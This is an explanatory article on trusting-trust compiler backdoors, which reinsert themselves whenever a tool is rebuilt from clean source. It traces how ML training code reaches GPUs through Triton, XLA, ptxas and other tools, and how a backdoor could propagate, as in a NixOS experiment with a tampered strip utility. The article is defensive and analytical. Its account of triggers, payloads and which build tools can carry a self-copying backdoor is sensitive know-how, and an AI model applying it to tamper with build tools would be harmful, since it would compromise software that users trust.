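# Trusting-trust compiler attacks and diverse double-compiling in machine-learning toolchains

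## How can a compiler carry a backdoor that its source code does not show?

A compiler translates the source code that people write into a binary, a file of instructions that a machine can run. A trusting-trust attack is a backdoor in the binary of a compiler or other build tool that reinserts itself whenever someone rebuilds the tool from clean source code. Reading the source code does not reveal the backdoor because the source code does not contain it.

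Two US Air Force officers, Karger and Schell (1974), first described the attack publicly in *Multics Security Evaluation*. Ten years later, Thompson (1984) used his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, to describe a working version that he had built into the C compiler of Unix, the operating system he helped create. The attack matters to anyone who treats reviewed source code as evidence of what a computer will do, including the builders of machine-learning systems, whose training scripts pass through several compilers on the way to the chip.

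### From source code to binary

Some compilers produce machine code directly. Others, including the widely used C compiler GCC, produce assembly language, a text in which each line stands for roughly one machine instruction, and a second program, the assembler, turns that text into machine code. A linker then joins the separately compiled pieces into one file that can run. The compiler, assembler, linker and other programs involved make up the toolchain. A specialist can read a binary with effort, but Wheeler (2009) argues in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, the standard work on the subject, that a modern compiler is too large and changes too often for repeated close review of its binary to be practical.

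A compiler is itself a program that has to be compiled. Most compilers are written in the language they compile (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025, *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*). Modern GCC is a C++ program that compiles C++. The standard Java development kit is a Java program, and building it requires an existing copy of the kit. Such compilers are called self-hosting, because an earlier version builds the next. Each compiler binary therefore depends on a series of older binaries, going back to a first one that was made another way. Tim Hart and Mike Levin wrote the first self-hosting compiler, for the language Lisp, at MIT in 1962. They compiled it using an existing Lisp interpreter, a program that runs source code without compiling it.

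A compiler binary can contain information from the earlier binaries used to build it, even after that information has been removed from the source. Thompson's lecture gives a harmless example. C programmers write the vertical tab, an unprintable character, as `\v`, and the compiler has to replace those two characters with the numeric code 11. The compiler's author must first type 11 into the compiler's source and rebuild. The new binary can translate `\v`, so the author can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. The source now defines `\v` circularly, as `\v`, and no longer shows the number. Later compilers built from this source still translate `\v` correctly because each is compiled by a binary that already contains the number.

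### The Air Force evaluation

The Air Force wanted to know whether one machine running Multics, a time-sharing operating system sold by Honeywell, could safely serve users with Secret and Top Secret clearances at once. Karger and Schell spent part of 1972 and 1973 breaking into Multics. They reasoned that an intruder who relies on an existing flaw may lose access when somebody repairs it, and so will want to install a "trap door", their term for a backdoor.

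The team considered whether to put a trap door in the source code, where any careful reader could find it, or in the binary. A binary trap door would not appear in the program listings, but it would disappear as soon as the maintainers recompiled the program. The team ran into this problem after planting a simple binary trap door in one routine of the Multics system at MIT. They learned that the next release would recompile that routine, so they moved the trap door to another. When they briefed Honeywell in the spring of 1973, the company removed the trap door by recompiling.

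Karger and Schell described how a trap door could survive recompilation if it were put in the compiler. Most of the Multics supervisor, the privileged core of the system, was written in PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. An intruder could alter the compiler so that it added a trap door whenever it compiled a supervisor module. Because the compiler also compiled itself, the trap door could, in their words, "maintain itself" when the compiler was recompiled.

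They proposed this version but did not build it. They estimated that it would take perhaps five times the effort in their cost table. The table listed 257 working hours and $1,560 of computer time for the whole exercise, and 18 hours and $80 for the simple trap door. They added that even several hundred times as much would be a nominal sum to a foreign agent.

### Thompson's construction

Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force document that he could no longer identify. In *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler*, Cox (2023) obtained the original code from him and dated it to the first half of 1975, probably within a year of the Multics report. The code consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script.

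The attack starts with a compiler altered to recognise one particular program. Thompson chose login, which checks passwords on Unix. When source code matched a pattern taken from login, his compiler produced a login binary that accepted either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew. It compiled all other programs normally.

Anyone who glanced through the compiler's source would have seen this addition, and if Thompson had deleted it, the next rebuild would have produced a clean compiler. So he added a second pattern that matched the compiler's own source. When the compiler found a match, it inserted both additions into the new compiler binary.

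The inserted code has to contain the text of everything it will insert later, including the part that does the inserting. Written out directly, that text would have to contain its own text, and so on without end. The solution is the technique used by programs that print their own source code. Such a program stores one copy of its text as data, with a gap where the data belongs. It prints the copy, and when it reaches the gap, it prints the copy again as data, so one stored copy is enough. Thompson remarked that a program of this kind can carry any amount of extra material, and in his compiler the extra material was the backdoor.

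Thompson then compiled the altered source with the ordinary compiler, installed the result as the official compiler, and removed his additions from the source. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (de Oliveira Silva and Quintão Pereira, 2025) divides this sequence into insertion, bootstrapping, attack and propagation. The table shows the sequence across generations of the compiler.

| Compiler generation | Which compiler builds it | Its source | Its binary | The login program it makes from clean source |
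|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: before the attack | an earlier clean one | clean | clean | clean |
| 1: the attacker's build | generation 0 | contains both additions | backdoored | backdoored |
| 2: first rebuild after the attacker restores the source | generation 1 | clean | backdoored | backdoored |
| 3 and later | the generation before | clean | backdoored | backdoored, while the patterns still match |

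Only generation 1 ever has incriminating source code, and the attacker needs that source for a single build.

### Why reading and rebuilding both miss it

A reviewer who arrives at generation 2 or later can read and understand every line of the source for the compiler and login, and correctly report that it contains no backdoor, but this does not show that the binary is free of one.

The natural next move is to rebuild the compiler from the reviewed source and see whether the result matches the installed copy. A little notation, which Wheeler also uses, shows why this fails. Write *c(s, b)* for the binary that comes out when compiler binary *b* compiles source *s*. Let *s* be the clean source, *g* the good binary and *e* the backdoored one. For a compiler that gives the same output every time and has already been through one round of compiling itself,

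*c(s, g) = g* and *c(s, e) = e*.

Both binaries reproduce themselves exactly from the same clean source. The auditor gets a perfect match either way.

Cox ran Thompson's code in an emulator of the 1970s system and built two compilers, a clean one of 10,724 bytes and a backdoored one of 12,918. When each compiled the same unmodified source file, it produced a compiler the same size as itself. The backdoored compiler reproduced itself bit for bit after one more round of compilation, which was needed because the compiler records a file name in its output. Cox installed it, rebuilt both the compiler and the login program from clean source, and logged in as administrator with the secret password. An auditor could notice the 2,194 extra bytes only by comparing the compiler with one known to be clean, and an auditor who had a clean compiler could use that instead.

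Compiler developers routinely run the compiler bootstrap test. They build the compiler, use the result to build it again, use that result to build it a third time, and compare the last two binaries. This catches many accidental errors, but Wheeler notes that a backdoored compiler can pass the test because every binary in the series descends from the same backdoored binary.

Ordinary testing will almost never find the altered login program, because it behaves correctly until somebody types the secret password. A tool that automatically compared a binary with its source would have to follow all the rearranging that an optimising compiler does, so it would be about as complicated as a compiler and as hard to trust. Inspecting the binary requires a disassembler, a program that displays machine code in readable form, and according to Wheeler, Thompson had subverted that too in his demonstration.

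A bug gave away Thompson's compiler, which he had arranged for another group at Bell Labs, known as PWB, to copy. According to Cox, who compared many tellings of the story, a mistake in the self-copying code added one byte to a stored string at each rebuild. The PWB programmers noticed that their compiler kept growing, and they eventually stopped the backdoor from copying itself and had a clean compiler again. Cox's account corrects Wheeler's statement that nobody ever detected the attack. Thompson recalled in 2023 that the programmers stopped the backdoor without finding out what it was. Both accounts agree that it never left Bell Labs, and in either case a more careful programmer's backdoor would have gone unnoticed for longer.

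### Triggers, payloads and fragility

"Trigger" and "payload", Wheeler's terms for the parts of the attack, are now the usual ones. A trigger is the condition that activates a hidden function, such as input that matches the source code of the login program. A payload is the code that then runs, or that the compiler inserts. A useful attack needs at least two triggers, one for the program the attacker wants to control and one for the compiler itself, so that the backdoor survives the compiler's next rebuild.

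Each trigger assumes something about what future source code will look like. If the compiler's developers rewrite the passage that the second trigger looks for, the trigger no longer fires and the next binary lacks the backdoor, even if nobody knew it was there. A trigger may also fire on the wrong program and cause a visible fault, or a payload may stop working because the code around it has changed. Wheeler calls this susceptibility to failure "fragility".

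Thompson's code was fragile in this way because it looked for the exact wording of a few lines. Cox found that it could not have reproduced itself on the previous release of Unix. In that release, the part of the compiler that held the backdoor skipped any file whose first character was not a "#", and the compiler's own source file began with a different character. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, still list the need to recognise changing source code as a main difficulty of the classic attack, though they avoid it by putting their own backdoor in a tool that never handles source code.

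Wheeler thinks defenders should take little comfort from the fragility of these backdoors. An attacker can plant many narrow triggers, aimed at different parts of the compiler and at different target programs, so that a rewrite that disables one leaves others working. If some fail, the attacker may be able to use the rest to get back in and install new ones. A backdoor that misfires will probably look like an obscure compiler bug, which programmers tend to work around without investigating.

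Wheeler grants that more triggers mean more chances of discovery, so a cautious attacker may use few. His reply is also an argument about what a patient attacker could do, and no long-running trial supports it. Malka and colleagues observe that few documented implementations exist and that it remains unclear how long such a backdoor would persist in practice. The most plausible reading is that the backdoor's fragility protects a fast-changing compiler against an intruder who gets in once. It protects much less against a government that can keep people working on the attack for years, which is the attacker Karger and Schell had in mind.

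### The binaries at the start of the chain

If rebuilding with a bad compiler only makes another bad compiler, the binaries that came first are suspect too. The binaries from which builders make all of a system's other software are called its bootstrap seed. In GNU Guix, a Linux distribution that takes unusual care over this problem, the seed was once about 250 MiB of binaries that nobody could audit, according to *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022).

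A reproducible build produces a bit-for-bit identical binary from the same source and tools, so outsiders can repeat it and confirm that a published binary matches its published source. This alone does not protect against a trusting-trust attack. Drexel and colleagues warn that if all the outsiders run the same compromised compiler, they will all reproduce the same malicious file. A bootstrappable build starts from a seed small enough for people to inspect and builds every later tool from source.

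Neither property by itself restores a practical way to verify independently that a binary corresponds to its source, which the attack takes away according to *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Wheeler's remedy, diverse double-compiling, rebuilds the suspect compiler using a second, independent one and compares the result with the original.

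This kind of backdoor can also hide outside the compiler. Karger and Schell wrote in a footnote that an assembler would work equally well. Thompson said he could have picked any program that handles other programs, including the loader, which places a program in memory, or even the processor's microcode. He added that the backdoor would be harder to detect at lower levels.

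## Which programs turn a training script into GPU instructions, and which of them are closed?

A Python training script passes through a long chain of programs before an NVIDIA GPU can run it, and any of them could carry a backdoor like Thompson's. Most of the chain is open source, although most users download it prebuilt, and the program that generates the final machine code is closed.

A single operation is enough to follow the chain. Training a neural network consists largely of matrix multiplications, in which each entry of the result *C* is a sum of products:

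*C*[i, j] = Σₖ *A*[i, k] × *B*[k, j]

In Python, matrix multiplication is one line, `C = A @ B`. On the GPU it runs as a kernel, a small program that many threads run at once. A fast kernel divides *C* into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a group of threads, which load matching blocks of *A* and *B* and add up the partial products. A programmer or compiler has to choose the size of the tiles, where to keep them in memory and how to share the work among the threads, and the best choices differ from chip to chip.

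Compilers translate a training script from Python into machine code through several intermediate representations (IRs), which they optimise along the way. On NVIDIA hardware, the program's last two forms are PTX, a published and readable instruction language for a virtual GPU, and SASS, the machine code that the chips run. NVIDIA documents SASS only in part. A closed NVIDIA program called ptxas translates PTX into SASS.

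### PyTorch through Triton

By default, PyTorch, the widely used training framework, runs this line by calling cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed library of linear-algebra routines. cuBLAS contains kernels that NVIDIA compiled in advance, so PyTorch compiles nothing. If the script enables compilation, PyTorch's Dynamo component records the Python operations as a graph, and its Inductor component generates kernels from the graph. Inductor still sends most matrix multiplications to cuBLAS unless the user turns on autotuning, which times several versions of a kernel on the user's machine and keeps the fastest. With autotuning on, Inductor also tries kernels written in Triton, an open-source language and compiler for writing GPU kernels in Python. Programmers can also write Triton kernels themselves.

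Triton's compiler first turns the Python function into Triton IR, which describes operations on whole tiles. It then rewrites this as TritonGPU IR, which adds how each tile's elements are distributed across threads. Both IRs are built with MLIR, a tool for building IRs that is part of the open-source compiler framework LLVM. Triton next converts the code to LLVM's own IR, which LLVM's NVPTX backend translates into PTX. Triton then runs ptxas to produce a cubin, a file of GPU machine code in NVIDIA's format, and caches it for the next run. All of this happens while the training program is running, which is called just-in-time (JIT) compilation.

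Anyone can read the source code of every step before ptxas, but Trifonov (2026), in *A Principled ML Compiler Stack in 5,000 Lines of Python*, estimates that reading any one production compiler of this kind from top to bottom would take several weeks.

Few people build these programs themselves. Triton's *Installation* page offers a wheel (a prebuilt Python package) and instructions for building from source. Even the source build downloads prebuilt LLVM libraries if it finds no LLVM on the machine. Someone who builds Triton from source therefore normally compiles only Triton's own code and gets the LLVM code that writes the PTX as a binary.

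The build also brings in closed programs. In mid-2024 Triton's setup script downloaded ptxas and two NVIDIA tools for inspecting GPU binaries, cuobjdump and nvdisasm, from NVIDIA's channel on the package site Anaconda. The finished package, under the permissive MIT licence, contains a closed assembler. An auditor who views the machine code with the bundled tools relies on the supplier of the program under suspicion, much like the users of the disassembler Thompson subverted.

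A builder can avoid these downloads. The setup script accepts the path of another copy of ptxas, and packagers for one Linux distribution wrote a patch that stops every download. They still had to get a ptxas binary from NVIDIA, because its source code is not public.

### JAX through XLA

JAX, a Python library from Google, uses XLA, an open-source compiler that also supports TensorFlow and turns a whole model into kernels. JAX traces the Python function and passes the result to XLA in StableHLO, a versioned set of high-level operations in which a matrix multiplication is still a single operation. OpenXLA's *XLA architecture* explains that XLA converts this into an internal form called HLO and applies optimizations that work on any chip, such as removing repeated calculations. A backend for the particular kind of chip then continues the compilation.

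OpenXLA's *From HLO to Thunks* describes the GPU backend's next steps. The backend divides the work among devices, simplifies the graph and decides how to lay out each array in memory. Then, with help from autotuning, it chooses how to carry out the multiplication. It can fuse the multiplication with neighbouring operations and pass the result to Triton's compiler, which XLA contains, or it can replace the multiplication with a call to a library such as cuBLAS. LLVM again produces PTX for the kernels that XLA generates. The finished program is a list of "thunks", each of which launches a kernel, calls a library or does some similar job.

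The same line of Python can run either a kernel generated by open-source code or one that NVIDIA compiled privately, and a timing measurement may decide which. An auditor cannot determine what ran from XLA's source code alone. XLA can write the HLO to files before and after optimisation, which at least records the choice.

JAX depends on several NVIDIA files even when it generates its own kernels. On a machine with its own installation of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming platform, JAX searches the system's list of program directories for ptxas and for nvlink, NVIDIA's linker for GPU code. Which ptxas it finds depends on how the machine is set up. JAX also needs libdevice, NVIDIA's library of mathematical functions, supplied as LLVM bitcode, the binary form of LLVM IR. The JAX team strongly recommends installing CUDA from prebuilt wheels, which is easier.

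### CUDA C++ through nvcc

A programmer who wants full control can write the multiplication in CUDA C++, which is C++ with additions for the GPU, and compile it with NVIDIA's nvcc, which mostly runs other programs. It separates the GPU code from the code for the ordinary processor and sends the latter to a standard C++ compiler such as GCC. NVIDIA says the GPU code goes through its "proprietary" compilers and assembler. It also warns that the steps inside nvcc may change with any release and that users must not copy them into build scripts, so an audit of one release's steps may not hold for the next.

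NVIDIA's nvcc compiles GPU code with a closed compiler called cicc. Most of what outsiders know about its internals comes from *CICC v13.0*, a reference based on decompiling the binary, which means reconstructing readable code from machine code. According to this reference, cicc is a 60 MB program in which a commercial C++ front end from the Edison Design Group feeds a heavily modified private copy of LLVM 20, to which NVIDIA has added 35 optimisation passes. NVIDIA's page *CUDA LLVM Compiler* confirms that nvcc builds on LLVM. LLVM's licence permits closed derivatives, and the public source does not include NVIDIA's private additions.

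Clang, LLVM's C and C++ compiler, is an open alternative for this step because it can also turn CUDA C++ into PTX. It does not remove the need for ptxas, and its source code includes a search for the ptxas binary as a way of finding the CUDA installation.

In an ordinary nvcc build, cicc writes PTX and ptxas turns it into a cubin. Then nvcc packs one or more cubins, often with the PTX, into a container called a fatbin and embeds it in the program.

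### Where the routes meet

Code generated along any of the three routes passes through PTX. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* gives Triton as an example of a language whose compiler targets PTX. Pallas, JAX's own kernel language, began compiling its Triton-based kernels to PTX by default in 2026, according to NVIDIA's *JAX Release 26.06*.

PTX is not the instruction set of any real chip, so ptxas has much more to do than an ordinary assembler. NVIDIA writes that it "behaves more like a compiler than a traditional assembler". When an assembler translates each line into one instruction, a reviewer can audit it by comparing input and output directly, but ptxas reorders, merges and removes instructions, so its output can't be checked against its input line by line.

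A cubin runs only on a limited family of chips. To make a program work on later GPUs, developers include PTX in the fatbin, and the GPU driver compiles it when the program starts or first needs the code. In NVIDIA's example, a program contains machine code for chips of compute capability 7.0, 8.0 and 8.6 (the company's version numbers for GPU features) and PTX for 7.0. None of that machine code can run on a GPU of capability 9.0, so the driver generates new machine code from the PTX. An audit of the three cubins would therefore not cover the code that the GPU executes.

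The driver's JIT compiler for PTX is closed too. NVIDIA published source code for its Linux kernel modules in 2022, but the compiler is in the user-space part of the driver, which remains closed.

PTX can also be compiled outside ptxas and the driver. NVIDIA's *PTX Compiler APIs* describe a library that lets an application compile PTX without starting a separate program. Mosaic GPU, one of JAX's kernel compilers, has moved away from running ptxas as a separate process. According to JAX's *[Mosaic GPU] Use a custom pass to compile PTX to CUBIN*, that method did not work reliably in all environments, and the replacement goes through an interface that XLA uses for its PTX compilers.

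These routes can give different results. Ozen, in *[mlir][gpu] Improving Cubin Serialization with ptxas Compiler*, a change to LLVM, explains the switch from the driver's compiler to ptxas by saying that the driver did not always produce the same binary. A machine used for training can easily have one ptxas from the CUDA toolkit, another inside Triton's package and a third PTX compiler in the driver. Checking one of them does not show which one made the kernel that ran.

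The precompiled libraries can bypass PTX, where the other routes meet. When PyTorch or XLA calls a cuBLAS kernel that already exists as machine code for the installed GPU, the user's machine doesn't process PTX or run ptxas for that kernel. NVIDIA generated the machine code on its own computers, whatever tools it used.

### Inside ptxas

The fullest public account of ptxas is *PTXAS v13.0*, a companion to the cicc reference. Like that reference, it relies on an outsider's decompilation rather than NVIDIA's source code. It covers version 13.0.88, which NVIDIA built on 20 August 2025. The file is about 37.7 MB, and the decompiler found 40,185 functions in it, though NVIDIA had stripped their names. Unlike cicc, ptxas contains no LLVM code, and NVIDIA appears to have written its whole optimiser in-house.

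The work falls into stages:

- A front end of about 3 MB reads the PTX, checks that each instruction is valid for the chosen chip and builds an internal form that the reference calls Ori IR.
- An optimiser of about 8 MB runs a pipeline of 159 phases. Among other things, they decide which values occupy the chip's registers, recompute some values to save registers, and reorder instructions so that threads spend less time waiting for memory.
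- A back end of about 14 MB writes the SASS. It has some 4,000 separate functions for encoding different variants of instructions, each of which fills in the fields of a 128-bit machine word.
- A last stage packs the result into a cubin, along with information that the driver needs, such as how many registers the kernel uses.

The encoding functions contain much of the information that NVIDIA leaves out of its public SASS documentation, which is one reason a replacement for ptxas would be hard to write.

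The output of ptxas also depends on more than the PTX. Besides about 100 command-line options, the reference describes 1,294 internal settings, which ptxas can read from environment variables and files. NVIDIA disguised the names of these settings in the binary with ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. ROT13 offers no real protection, and its use here is not a sign of malice. However, a record of how someone built a kernel is incomplete without these settings. NVIDIA has since documented an experimental "Advanced Controls File", which overrides the default behaviour of nvcc and ptxas to speed up a particular workload.

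The linker, nvlink, contains a second complete copy of the translator. According to *Embedded ptxas*, from the same series, this copy makes up about 95% of the linker's 25.2 MB of code, and the part that links is only about 1.2 MB. The two copies come from the same code base. The one in nvlink runs when the linker receives PTX directly or optimises across several files at once. Anyone who replaced the standalone ptxas with a trusted program would still be running NVIDIA's version in those builds.

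Anyone who has the same release can check the file size, the text strings and the list of libraries, but the purposes given for the functions are an outsider's interpretation. The reference is also inconsistent in places, giving 1,294 internal settings in one sentence and about 2,100 in the next. Five functions in the nvlink copy, each between 204 and 280 KB, were too large for the decompiler. Four of them choose machine instructions for particular generations of GPU and the fifth expands instructions into their final form, so the missing code is in places where a hidden change would matter. The reference also identifies a handful of functions as hooks for injecting bugs on purpose. Compiler developers use such hooks to test whether their checks catch mistakes, and nothing in the reference suggests another use. The broad picture of a large optimising compiler written in-house is well supported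 and matches NVIDIA's own description, but the decompilation falls far short of showing that the program has no backdoor.

### The CUDA Tile route

Since late 2025 NVIDIA has offered CUDA Tile, which gives other compilers a way to target its GPUs without generating PTX. NVIDIA introduced it because of the tensor cores, the GPU units that multiply small matrices. Code written thread by thread has to specify which threads cooperate on each multiplication, and the number has changed with the hardware, from 8 on the Volta generation to 32 on Ampere and 128 on Hopper, according to NVIDIA's slides *Introduction to CUDA Tile* (2026). With CUDA Tile, the programmer describes operations on whole tiles, and NVIDIA's compiler divides the work among threads. The slides describe its intermediate form, Tile IR, as another instruction set for a virtual GPU, alongside PTX.

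Triton already describes its kernels in tiles, which makes them well suited to Tile IR. In January 2026, NVIDIA's *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton* presented a backend that translates Triton kernels into Tile IR instead of PTX. Users switch it on by setting the environment variable `ENABLE_TILE=1`. At that point, the backend was an incubator project outside the main Triton compiler. Users had to build it from source, it needed a Blackwell GPU, and it did not yet support every Triton operation.

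NVIDIA has since extended CUDA Tile to C++ and to Hopper GPUs, with version 13.3 of the CUDA toolkit. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* (2026) for the Tile IR specification, dated 26 October, also list a developer preview for the coming Rubin generation.

NVIDIA has open-sourced a good part of this route. The *CUDA Tile IR* repository contains the IR's definition as an MLIR dialect, Python bindings, a bytecode reader and writer, and a conformance test suite, all under the Apache 2.0 licence. NVIDIA does not accept outside contributions for now, but anyone may inspect and build the code.

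The tools in the repository do not produce machine code. Its example uses an open tool to turn a small program into Tile IR bytecode, then calls `tileiras`, a binary from the CUDA toolkit, to turn the bytecode into a cubin. The user can instead skip `tileiras` and let the driver compile the bytecode when the program loads. NVIDIA's *Stability* page for the specification describes the same two options. The Julia version of CUDA Tile has its own open-source compiler, but NVIDIA explains that `tileiras` still does the final compilation to machine code.

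More of the compilation therefore happens in the closed step on the new route. PTX specifies what each thread does, while with Tile IR, `tileiras` determines that, as well as where to store each tile and how to move it through memory. A reviewer who reads the Tile IR for the matrix multiplication sees less of what the GPU will do than one who reads the PTX. The published specification and tests could still help someone write an independent compiler for Tile IR.

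### AMD, Google and Huawei

The last step is closed by NVIDIA's choice, not technical necessity. For AMD GPUs, Triton and XLA take the same path as far as LLVM IR. LLVM's open-source AMDGPU backend then writes AMD machine code directly, with no counterpart to ptxas, and LLVM's linker, lld, packs it into a file in AMD's HSACO format. AMD also publishes manuals for its GPU instructions and the source code of rocBLAS, its counterpart to cuBLAS. Most users still install these tools as prebuilt binaries, and the firmware on the chips is closed. But an independent party could rebuild the whole compiler from source, which nobody outside NVIDIA can do for ptxas.

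Google's TPUs, its own machine-learning chips, are closer to the NVIDIA case. XLA includes CPU and GPU backends, according to OpenXLA, but Google distributes the TPU code generator separately, as a binary library called libtpu. JAX programs for TPUs therefore start in the same open compiler and end in a closed one, with no published counterpart to PTX just before the last step.

Triton-ascend, a public version of Triton for Huawei's Ascend chips, uses a specific version of LLVM and adds its own patches. Anyone can inspect the early compilation steps, but it is less clear how much of the final step, which produces Ascend machine code, is open.

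### The components by openness

| Component | Task | Source code | How it usually arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamo and Inductor | PyTorch code to a graph, and the graph to kernels | open | prebuilt, with PyTorch |
| Triton | Python kernels to LLVM IR | open | prebuilt wheel that includes ptxas |
| JAX and XLA | Python to StableHLO, HLO and LLVM IR | open | prebuilt wheels |
| LLVM, with its NVPTX backend | LLVM IR to PTX | open | prebuilt, even in most source builds of Triton |
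| Clang | CUDA C++ to PTX, in place of cicc | open | prebuilt |
| Tile IR dialect and bytecode tools | tile programs to Tile IR bytecode | open | source repository |
| cicc | CUDA C++ to PTX, under nvcc | closed | CUDA toolkit |
| libdevice | mathematical functions for kernels | closed, but supplied as LLVM bitcode | CUDA toolkit or wheels |
| ptxas | PTX to SASS | closed | CUDA toolkit, or inside Triton's wheel |
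| nvlink | links GPU code; contains a copy of ptxas | closed | CUDA toolkit |
| JIT compiler in the driver | PTX or Tile IR bytecode to SASS at run time | closed | NVIDIA driver |
| tileiras | Tile IR bytecode to SASS | closed | CUDA toolkit |
| cuBLAS | ready-made kernels, including matrix multiplication | closed | CUDA toolkit or wheels |
| LLVM's AMDGPU backend and lld | LLVM IR to AMD machine code | open | prebuilt |
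| libtpu | XLA programs to TPU machine code | closed | prebuilt, from Google |
| triton-ascend | Triton kernels towards Ascend machine code | open; final step unclear | public repository |

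## Where can a backdoor copy itself from one build tool to the next?

Thompson's backdoor survived because the compiler that carried it also built the next compiler. Most programs between a training script and a GPU play no part in building the next compiler, so a backdoor in one of them disappears when a clean copy replaces it. A defender needs to know which programs can pass a backdoor on, because one bad copy of such a program could contaminate years of later releases.

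Compilers are not the only candidates. Malka and colleagues built a complete trusting-trust attack around a small utility called strip.

### A tampered strip in NixOS

Compilers leave information in binaries, such as function names, that helps programmers find bugs but that the program doesn't need to run. GNU strip removes this information. Strip is part of binutils, the package that also contains the GNU assembler and linker. NixOS, a Linux distribution, builds each package from a recipe that gives the source code and the exact build steps, and by default it runs strip on the finished programs. Strip can therefore rewrite nearly every executable in the system, whatever language the programmers used.

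The NixOS bootstrap seed holds about twenty prebuilt programs, including a C compiler, binutils, the C library and a shell. NixOS uses them to build its "standard environment", the tools that build everything else. It does this in several stages, compiling binutils more than once. The finished environment doesn't need any file from the seed when it runs.

Malka and colleagues assume an attacker who can replace one executable in the seed but can't change any recipe or source code. Replacing the executable is difficult, but the attacker only has to succeed once. The attacker might break into the machine that produces or publishes the seed, misuse the right to update it, or persuade the maintainers to accept a new seed.

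The researchers put a tampered `strip` in the seed. NixOS runs `strip` on the packages it compiles, so when it built a new `strip` from clean source, the seed's tampered copy processed the result and added the backdoor. The new `strip` infected its successor in the same way. The `strip` in the final standard environment was therefore infected, and it added the payload to the programs that NixOS built from then on. The harmless payload printed a message when somebody started an infected program, but not during builds, where the message could have made packages' tests fail.

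The researchers then built the NixOS graphical installer, which contains 1,199 package outputs and 3,799 executables that a user can start. Of the 3,791 that start from the command line, 3,790 printed the message, including programs from the C, C++, Python, Rust, Go and Lua ecosystems. The exception was Firefox, whose build recipe disables strip. Every package built successfully, and none of the distribution's functional tests failed. These tests start a full virtual machine, operate graphical applications and install NixOS from scratch, but they were designed to detect broken software, not tampering.

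The experiment covered one version of the NixOS package collection on one type of processor. Other distributions bootstrap differently and may not run strip by default. The prototype also skipped shared libraries (files of compiled code that other programs load) and some executables with their libraries built in. Malka and colleagues regard these gaps as shortcuts in a research prototype, which is probably right. But skipping shared libraries matters here because Python loads most of the compiled code in Triton, PyTorch and JAX from them, so the prototype would not have infected that code.

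The prototype was deliberately easy to find. Malka and colleagues point out that a real attacker could let the backdoor pass silently from one `strip` to the next, perhaps for years, and change nothing else until it reached its intended target. They ran only one bootstrap, so long-term persistence is an inference, though a reasonable one. Thompson's backdoor was fragile mainly because it depended on the compiler's source, whereas this one depends on the file format of Linux executables, which changes far more slowly. Diverse double-compiling would miss the backdoor if the same `strip` processed both compilers being compared.

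### What a tool needs to pass a backdoor on

Malka and colleagues give three conditions for a tool to carry a backdoor from one copy of itself to the next:

- The build trusts a ready-made copy of the tool before it builds the tool from source.
- An earlier copy of the tool modifies the new copy.
- The new copy later does the same to its own successor.

Malka and colleagues checked nearly forty utilities that the standard NixOS build steps call by name. Only patchelf meets the conditions as clearly as strip does. It adjusts the paths where a program looks for its libraries, and NixOS runs it over new programs, including each new patchelf. The copying tools cp and install could plausibly carry a backdoor too, since an earlier build of install puts the new one in place, but that depends on each package's installation commands. They excluded make, sed, tar and gzip because these tools do not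 normally rewrite finished executables.

That exclusion seems too broad, because a tampered program can do more than its normal job. Builders usually run an existing make to build the next one, and the existing make has permission to write in the directory where the new one appears. A tampered make could alter the new one there, and a tampered sed could alter source code before it reaches the compiler. Tampering by strip would be harder to spot in a log of file accesses, because strip normally modifies compiled programs and make has no reason to.

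The conditions can therefore be read strictly, so that the tool's ordinary job must be to modify its successor, or more loosely, so that the tool only has to run with write access while somebody builds its successor. The following results for the GPU toolchain use the strict reading.

| Tool | Do builders trust a ready-made copy first? | Does an earlier copy modify or produce the new one? | Does the new copy do the same later? | Can it sustain a self-copying backdoor? |
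|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC or Clang | yes | yes, by compiling it | yes | yes |
| strip | yes | yes, by stripping it | yes | yes, as the NixOS experiment showed |
| Linker for CPU programs (GNU ld or LLVM's lld) | yes | yes, when builders use it to link itself | yes | yes |
| CPython, the standard Python interpreter | sometimes | only by generating some of its C source, which stays readable | the same | hardly |
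| LLVM | yes, inside an existing Clang | yes, when Clang compiles LLVM | yes | yes, through Clang |
| Triton | usually, as a wheel | no, it compiles GPU kernels | no | no |
| XLA | usually, as a wheel | no, apart from an optional feature of Clang | no, with the same exception | not in ordinary builds |
| ptxas | yes, always | no, it writes GPU code | no | no |

Only the result for strip comes from an experiment. The NixOS seed also contains GCC and the GNU linker, so the study directly supports their place in the first column. The remaining entries are inferences from the conditions and from how developers normally build these programs.

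LLVM needs the most careful analysis because the toolchain uses several copies of it. The copy inside Triton compiles kernels to PTX and never compiles LLVM itself. The copy inside Clang compiles C++ programs for CPUs, including new versions of LLVM, so a backdoor there could reproduce itself whenever somebody used Clang to build LLVM. It could also insert a payload into LLVM's NVPTX backend and so reach the kernels that Triton and XLA compile. Clean Triton source code would not protect anyone who builds it with prebuilt LLVM libraries that contain the payload.

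CPython is mostly C code, so a C compiler builds it. Its developers use an existing Python to generate parts of the C source, such as the parser, but they keep the generated code in the public repository, where a reader could find a backdoor. CPython matters more when other projects run it during their builds. For example, Triton's setup script is written in Python, so a tampered interpreter could change what the script does.

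Builds often download that interpreter. Nesbitt (2026), in *GitHub Actions security in Python packages*, surveyed the automated workflows that publish Python packages. About 2,700 of them use cibuildwheel to make their wheels. During each build, cibuildwheel downloads CPython and other programs from seven outside hosts without checking them against recorded hashes, short fingerprints that would reveal a changed file.

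### Why ptxas cannot close the loop alone

NVIDIA's assembler, ptxas, runs on a CPU, so NVIDIA has to build it with a CPU compiler, presumably one for C++. The output of ptxas runs only on a GPU, so ptxas can't produce the next version of itself or any other program in the toolchain. If NVIDIA builds a new release from clean source with clean tools, a backdoor in the old release can't copy itself into the new one.

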